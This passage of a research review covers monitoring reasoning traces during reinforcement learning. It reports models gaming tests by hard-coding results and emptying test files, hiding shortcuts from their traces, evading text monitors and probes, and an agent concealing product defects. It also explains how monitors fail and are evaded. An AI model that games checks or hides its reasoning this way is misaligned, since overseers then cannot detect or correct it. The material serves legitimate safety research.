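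Fanconi and colleagues used a similar check, labelling a trace as good if its answer matched the expert's. In one test on grade-school maths, this gave 56% accuracy, compared with 31% when they treated all of the policy's traces as bad. The check would not work for detecting shortcuts, because a shortcut often gives the expected answer.

A language-model judge can tell a bug from a shortcut, especially if it receives evidence that the monitor lacks, such as hidden-test results. Jiang and colleagues' main judge agreed with a second judge, from a different company, on 95.9% of 107,035 attempts. But their narrow first screen missed about a quarter of the shortcuts they eventually found. Most of the missed ones were failed attempts at hard-coding and test files that the model had emptied. A developer who updates a monitor during training can label far fewer outputs at a time than the 136,900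 that Jiang and colleagues labeled, but has to keep labeling as training continues.

People are slower still, so their time is best spent checking the judge. The human audit by Jiang and colleagues supports their judge's labels, though the annotator had a language model's help in reading the code and was not fully independent. Audits are most informative on outputs where the monitor and the judge both found nothing wrong, because comparing the two can't reveal errors they share. If people check 300 random outputs from this group and find no shortcuts, the true rate in the whole group could still be as high as 1%, which is common enough for training to reinforce them.

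An update can make the monitor worse if the judge that labels the training data misses the same shortcuts as the monitor. Suppose a sample contains 100 shortcuts and the monitor misses 20. A judge that also misses a fifth of shortcuts, but independently of the monitor, would correctly label 16 of those 20. If the judge tends to miss the same ones as the monitor, it might catch only 5. The other 15 would then be labeled as honest work, and refitting would train the monitor to give their wording low scores. A test set labeled by the same judge would not reveal the mistake.

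Wong and colleagues found signs of such an overlap. In three runs that used one language-model judge as the penalty, its accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in training, fell by 30% to 34% on the same outputs. All four used the same prompt, and the researchers caution that stronger judges or better prompts might have done better. Still, choosing a judge from another company is evidently not enough to make its errors independent.

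### A new target after every update

Refitting the monitor changes the policy's best response. The old evasive wording may no longer work, but the new monitor has errors too, and training starts selecting for outputs that exploit them, as with the second set of habits that Dynalize found. Data from earlier runs also protect a monitor mainly against what the policy did in those runs. Wong and colleagues tested a probe whose data came from runs with three random seeds. It held up when they repeated those seeds, but the policy learned to evade it in runs with new ones.

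Updating the monitor therefore works by giving the policy less time to exploit each error. The faster the policy adapts, the more often developers need to update. The word-frequency classifier lost much of its accuracy within 120 steps, so an update every 100 steps would have come too late. More frequent updates require more labels and keep changing the policy's reward.

A held-out monitor, which scores the same outputs as the training monitor but has no influence on the policy, can help developers notice when an update is due. If the training monitor's scores fall while the held-out monitor's stay high, the policy has probably found an error in the training monitor. This happened in the word-frequency experiment, where the unused detector still caught the evasive shortcuts. If both scores fall, developers need behaviour labels to tell whether the policy has improved or has found a weakness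 that both monitors share, as happened with the judges in Wong and colleagues' experiments.

The held-out monitor also becomes less useful for evaluation if developers act on its scores too often. Picking the best of 20 checkpoints by its score selects for models that it scores too favourably, much as best-of-n sampling selects for answers that a reward model scores too highly. Sending the outputs it flags to a judge is a good way to find the training monitor's misses, but its flags then affect the next refit. Developers who use the held-out monitor in either way need another monitor, or a fresh random sample with behaviour labels, to measure the result.

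## Keeping reasoning out of the reward, and using other evidence

A held-out monitor stays useful because training doesn't reward the policy for lowering the monitor's score. Developers can hold out every monitor of reasoning traces and leave the traces out of the reward. They can also use evidence that rewording a trace alone doesn't change to look for shortcuts, or reward traces for being informative. None of these methods requires a text monitor that stays accurate when the policy is trained against it.

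### Watching without penalising

The argument for keeping traces out of the reward is that developers can't use the same detector both to train the policy and to check it. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a blog post about OpenAI's 2025 experiment, states as a rule that developers should train on the output and never on the technique that reveals misbehaviour. If training doesn't penalise the traces that the monitor flags, a shortcut it misses gets no more reward than one it catches, so training doesn't favour wording that escapes detection.

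A drawback of keeping reasoning out of the reward is that a known fault goes uncorrected. In Jiang and colleagues' unpenalised runs, about 85% of passing solutions were shortcuts. A developer who only watched would have seen these shortcuts without stopping them.

Developers therefore have to fix the problems they find by monitoring in some other way. If the monitor shows that the policy deletes failing tests, the developer can make the test file read-only or score the program on hidden tests. Either change removes the reward for the shortcut, however the trace describes it. But these repairs take time, and many faults don't show up in any test. For example, hidden tests would not catch a model that picks the right option because of a leaked hint.

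### What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do

Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) illustrates why with the small run in which silent shortcuts more than tripled. A penalty for shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts less often without necessarily taking fewer.

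After its 2025 experiment, OpenAI similarly recommended training only against monitors that cannot read the trace, according to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*. OpenAI has since built a system that automatically detects when a grader, a language model whose scores feed into the reward, can read the traces. OpenAI applied the system to past training and found that graders could read the traces of several recent models, according to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories, which are complete attempts at a task.

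Anthropic evidently also means to keep traces away from its graders, but it has failed to do so more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that traces were exposed to graders in around 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that this was at least the second independent incident of this kind.

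It is hard to tell how much damage such accidents do. In OpenAI's case, a general measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected training, and access to the trace had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores. Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence, enough to remove about 80% of the extra concern the accident raised.

However, a rare effect could escape both checks. Suppose the policy mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. That is 15 trajectories in a million, too few to noticeably change an average, but a very large training run might still contain enough to teach the policy to stop mentioning the goal. The review gives a tentative 3% chance that the accident suppressed mentions of such goals or of other worrying things. Even then, the traces would probably reveal an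 attempt to do damage, but developers would have lost early evidence that the model has such a goal.

Outsiders can check little of this themselves. OpenAI has committed to reporting monitorability results for future frontier reasoning models as long as trace monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* calls for developers to give third parties access to traces and to publish four indicators: how natural the traces are, how faithful they are, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much the trace adds to detection. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them disclosed all four.

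### Pressure that remains

Keeping the trace out of the reward doesn't fully protect it. Penalising only a model's summary also led it to hide shortcuts in its trace, partly because GRPO gives the trace and the answer the same advantage.

Developers could compute two advantages instead. In the group of four, trace tokens would get the values for λ = 0, which are +0.25 for each answer that passes and −0.75 for the failure. Only the answer tokens would get the values for λ = 2. A safe-looking trace would then get no extra reward for leading to a safe-looking answer. But training would still reinforce traces that plan a shortcut while penalising the code that carries it out. The same parameters also produce both the trace and the answer, so training the answer to sound safe could still make the trace sound safe. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* introduces one mitigation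 for the extra reward and another for this spread from answer to trace. It reports a Pareto improvement, meaning a gain in one respect without a loss in another.

Developers can also select against a monitor without putting it in the reward. Suppose they train a model, read its traces with a monitor, and start again with a different recipe whenever they find misbehaviour. If 80% of recipes produce an honest model, 15% produce one that misbehaves openly and 5% produce one that misbehaves silently, the first model to pass has a 94% chance (80/85) of being honest. That is better than the 80% chance they would have without the monitor. But any misbehaving model that passes misbehaves silently, so the monitor can't detect it. This selection pressure is much weaker than the pressure from reinforcement learning, because developers might make a few dozen such choices, while a training run scores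 hundreds of thousands of outputs.

Redwood Research thinks it would be a mistake to focus too much on preventing training on traces. The effects that grading answers has on traces could easily matter more than accidentally grading a tiny share of the traces themselves. Companies also train new models on the outputs of older ones, which may pass on bad habits from the older models' traces.

Traces may become less informative even if training puts no pressure on them. OpenAI concluded in November that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they scale. In December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected evidence that base models with lower perplexity, which predict text better, can do more without written reasoning once developers have finished training them. Leaving traces alone preserves the evidence that models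 write down now, but it can't ensure that later models will write down reasoning they can do without writing.

### Evidence beyond the wording

Researchers have tested several detectors that use more than the wording of the trace. Of the four studies summarised below, only the HACKTRACE study used its detector as a penalty in reinforcement learning. Other researchers, including Wong and colleagues, have also used probes as penalties.

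| Method | What it measures | Use in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | internal states while the model writes its trace | detector |
| HACKTRACE | internal states while the model writes code | detector, penalty |
| TRACE | how early in the trace the model can already earn the reward | detector |
| Gradient fingerprints | how training on the trace would change the model's parameters | detector, filter for fine-tuning data |

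A linear probe multiplies each number in a model's internal state by a learned weight and adds up the results. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* found that such probes still had high recall after the policy had learned to fool a text monitor. The internal states during the trace and during the answer also became less closely related when the model took shortcuts. But the policy trained against the text monitor, so it gained nothing by changing its internal states to evade the probes. The result therefore doesn't show that the probes would keep working if training penalized what they detect, and high recall is useful only if false positives are rare.

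Jiang and colleagues did use their detector as a penalty. One version, called MultiMax, takes the model's internal states at two of its layers for each token of the response and computes a score u for that token. The score for the response is the average of the eight highest:

S = (sum of the eight largest u) / 8

The detector is trained on a single label for each attempt, so it must learn which tokens carry the evidence. It averages only the highest token scores, so hundreds of ordinary tokens can't dilute a few suspicious ones. Hiding only some of the evidence is also less effective than it was against the word-frequency classifier, where every changed word could lower the score a little. If 20 tokens have the same high score, the policy must lower the scores of more than 12 of them before S changes.

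The main reinforcement-learning comparison used another version, which learns how much weight to give each token. With a penalty weight of 10, the runs that continued to step 360 ended with no passing shortcuts on the evaluation problems, but about a fifth of the answers were empty. The detectors also reached an AUC of 0.96 to 1.00 on outputs written without the prompt that permits shortcuts.

However, training can change internal states as well as wording. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, a policy took fewer shortcuts but also learned to evade the probe used to penalise them. The two studies used different detectors, data and tasks, so it isn't clear why one detector kept working and the other didn't, and developers can't assume that HACKTRACE would keep working in much longer runs. Anwar and colleagues point out that outside auditors typically see only a model's outputs and traces,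 so they can't use this kind of detector.

TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation) doesn't require access to the model's internal states. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that taking a shortcut is usually less work than doing the task. They cut off a reasoning trace at several points, make the model answer immediately, and record the average reward at each point. The score is the area under the curve of average reward against the fraction of the trace used.

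Suppose the cuts come at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the trace. A model that copies a leaked answer might score 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which gives an area of 0.975. A model that works the answer out might score 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, which gives an area of 0.275. An output counts as a shortcut if its area is above the model's average before training.

In one test, a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on maths problems whose answers were disguised as problem numbers. TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter text monitor. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct.) On code, TRACE scored 0.6 and the text monitor less than 0.1. TRACE also caught models that worked through a maths problem normally and then added a minus sign to exploit a loophole for negative answers. These models already gave negative answers when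 the researchers cut the trace short.

The method fails if the policy stops writing traces, as one small model did. It also works only if the model needs the trace to solve the task honestly. As models become able to solve more tasks without writing out their reasoning, their honest answers will also come early, and the scores for honest and dishonest answers should move closer together.

There is also little reason to expect TRACE to keep working if it is used as a penalty. When Zhou and Tao penalised a closely related measure, at least one policy learned to settle on its shortcut only after the last point the monitor checked.

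Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) introduce gradient fingerprints in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*. For each trace, they compute the gradient, the direction in which changing the model's parameters would make that trace more likely. They hypothesize that honest work and shortcuts produce different gradients even when the text looks similar. The full gradient is too large to handle, so they compute it only for small sets of added parameters in five layers and compress it into a short vector, the fingerprint.

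A clustering algorithm then sorts the fingerprints into two groups. Someone reads the 16 outputs closest to the centre of each group and decides which group contains the shortcuts (in the experiments, strong language models did this). If d_s and d_h are the squared distances from an output's fingerprint to the centres of the shortcut group and the honest group, its score is

e^(−d_s) / ( e^(−d_s) + e^(−d_h) )

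On multiple-choice logic questions, the fingerprints reached an F1 of about 0.8, compared with 0.6 for TRACE and 0.4 for a text monitor. On code, the three scores were about 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. On maths, the fingerprints detected shortcuts early in training, before they became common, but did worse once more than 90% of outputs used shortcuts, because the clustering tends to produce groups of similar size.

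This method still depends partly on the wording of the trace. The gradient depends on the trace's text as well as on the model, and a reader labels the groups by noticing something odd in a few traces. If every shortcut came with a flawless-looking trace, the reader might not be able to tell which group was which.

Wang, Pham and colleagues used the fingerprints to choose data for rejection fine-tuning, in which a model learns from the best of its own outputs. This reduced shortcuts and improved performance on the real task. It was a mild test, because the filtering selects for outputs with good scores but probably applies much less pressure than hundreds of reinforcement-learning updates.

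### Rewarding informative traces

Anwar and colleagues don't penalise anything in the trace. In their paper on information theory, they reward the policy when its trace makes its answer easier to predict. The quantity they want to raise is I(O; Z | X), the mutual information between the answer O and the trace Z once the prompt X is known. For answer o_i and trace z_i in a group of K outputs to the same prompt x, they estimate it as

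Î_i = log π(o_i | z_i, x) − log( average over k of π(o_i | z_k, x) )

The first term measures how likely the answer is after its own trace, and the second how likely it is on average after all K traces in the group. If K is 4 and an answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the others, the average is 0.3, so the estimate is log 3, or about 1.1. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 after every trace, the estimate is zero. The experiments used groups of 16, which GRPO generates anyway. They also divided the estimate by the length of the answer and capped the resulting reward.

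The calculation needs no monitor or behaviour labels, because it uses only the policy's own probabilities. It can still discourage shortcuts. In one example from the maths task where any negative answer earned full reward, the trace arrived at 1/2 but the model answered −50. A model that answers −50 whatever it has written gets no reward for informativeness. A model trained with the informativeness reward answered 1/2, which was wrong but followed from its reasoning.

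When Anwar and colleagues added this term to a task reward and a monitor penalty, the monitor stayed much more accurate than it did without the term. Shortcuts disappeared on Python problems and never became established on the maths problems. When the model translated theorems into a formal language, shortcuts became less common but did not disappear.

The objective can also repair a model after other training. The reward is then only the informativeness term minus β times a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from the original ones, given the same prompt and trace. The researchers tried this on three models whose traces had become less useful for different reasons.

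The first was GPT-OSS-120B after training for short traces. The median trace had shrunk from 886 tokens to 256, and a judge's rating of how completely the traces covered the reasoning had fallen from 0.89 to 0.74. With β = 0.01, the repair brought the rating back to 0.86, but the median trace grew to 598 tokens. With β = 0.05, the rating reached 0.81 at 341 tokens. Task accuracy hardly changed. Some of the gain may come from the traces being longer, since *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer traces are typically easier to monitor.

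The second model had learned to take shortcuts on Python problems and evade a trace monitor. The repair returned the monitor's accuracy to about 79%, its level before any reinforcement learning, and the model took shortcuts less often than it originally had. In the newer experiments in the first section's table, the monitor still missed nearly half of the shortcuts after a similar repair.

The third was a customer-support agent trained on documents that described a company policy of concealing product defects, and then on documents about a monitor that detects such concealment. None of the documents about the monitor gave an example of disguised reasoning, yet the agent began leaving the defects out of its traces. It explicitly denied the defects in 75.7% of its answers. After 200 steps of repair, it disclosed them every time, and the trace monitor's accuracy rose from 72.8% to 100%. That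 100% is weak evidence of better monitoring, because with no deception left to detect, a monitor that called every answer honest would also have scored 100%.

The agent's behaviour could change because the divergence term compares answers only when they follow the same trace. If the trace changes, the answer can change with it without a penalty.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues also applied the objective to models with undamaged traces. This made unsafe responses easier to predict for both probes and monitors that read the traces.

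### Gaming the informativeness reward

Anwar and colleagues suggest that a policy could exploit this reward by copying its answer into the trace, though they didn't observe this. A copied program would at least show a trace monitor any hard-coded test results. But if the model relied on a leaked hint, the copied answer wouldn't reveal why the model chose it.

The reward also pays for any information about the answer, whether or not it concerns misbehaviour. If Y is the behaviour label,

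I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

A monitor depends on the first term on the right, but the policy can increase the total by raising only the second. For example, its reasoning could include the variable names it will use but omit that it will hard-code the tests.

The effect on a particular topic can be uneven. Qwen3-32B was tested on prompts that contained clues that it was in an evaluation, and on realistic versions without those clues. Before training, 11.8% of traces mentioned being evaluated. After training, the figure was 28.1% with β = 1 and 7.2% with β = 0.1, with one run for each setting. The researchers leave open whether the rise came from reasoning that the model had previously left out or from a broader change in behaviour.

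A more serious weakness is that only the policy has to understand the trace. Suppose a trace works out 12 and the policy always answers with the negative of its result. The trace then predicts −12 perfectly and earns the full informativeness reward, while a monitor that reads only the trace finds nothing wrong. Models in the TRACE experiments learned to do something close to this on maths problems with the same loophole. Developers could have a different model estimate the probabilities, so that the trace had to make sense to that model too. But if that model stayed fixed, the policy could learn to exploit its errors, as with any other frozen scorer.

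Deliberate gaming has been rare so far, even when the prompt explained the grading. But rewarding informativeness makes it less useful as a measurement. On the Python problems, when the policy trained on the task and monitor rewards alone, informativeness and monitor accuracy fell together, with an average correlation of 0.84. Adding informativeness to the reward lowered the correlation to 0.19. Some drop is expected when informativeness stays high throughout, but the weak correlation means that developers can't take a high value as a sign that the monitor is accurate.
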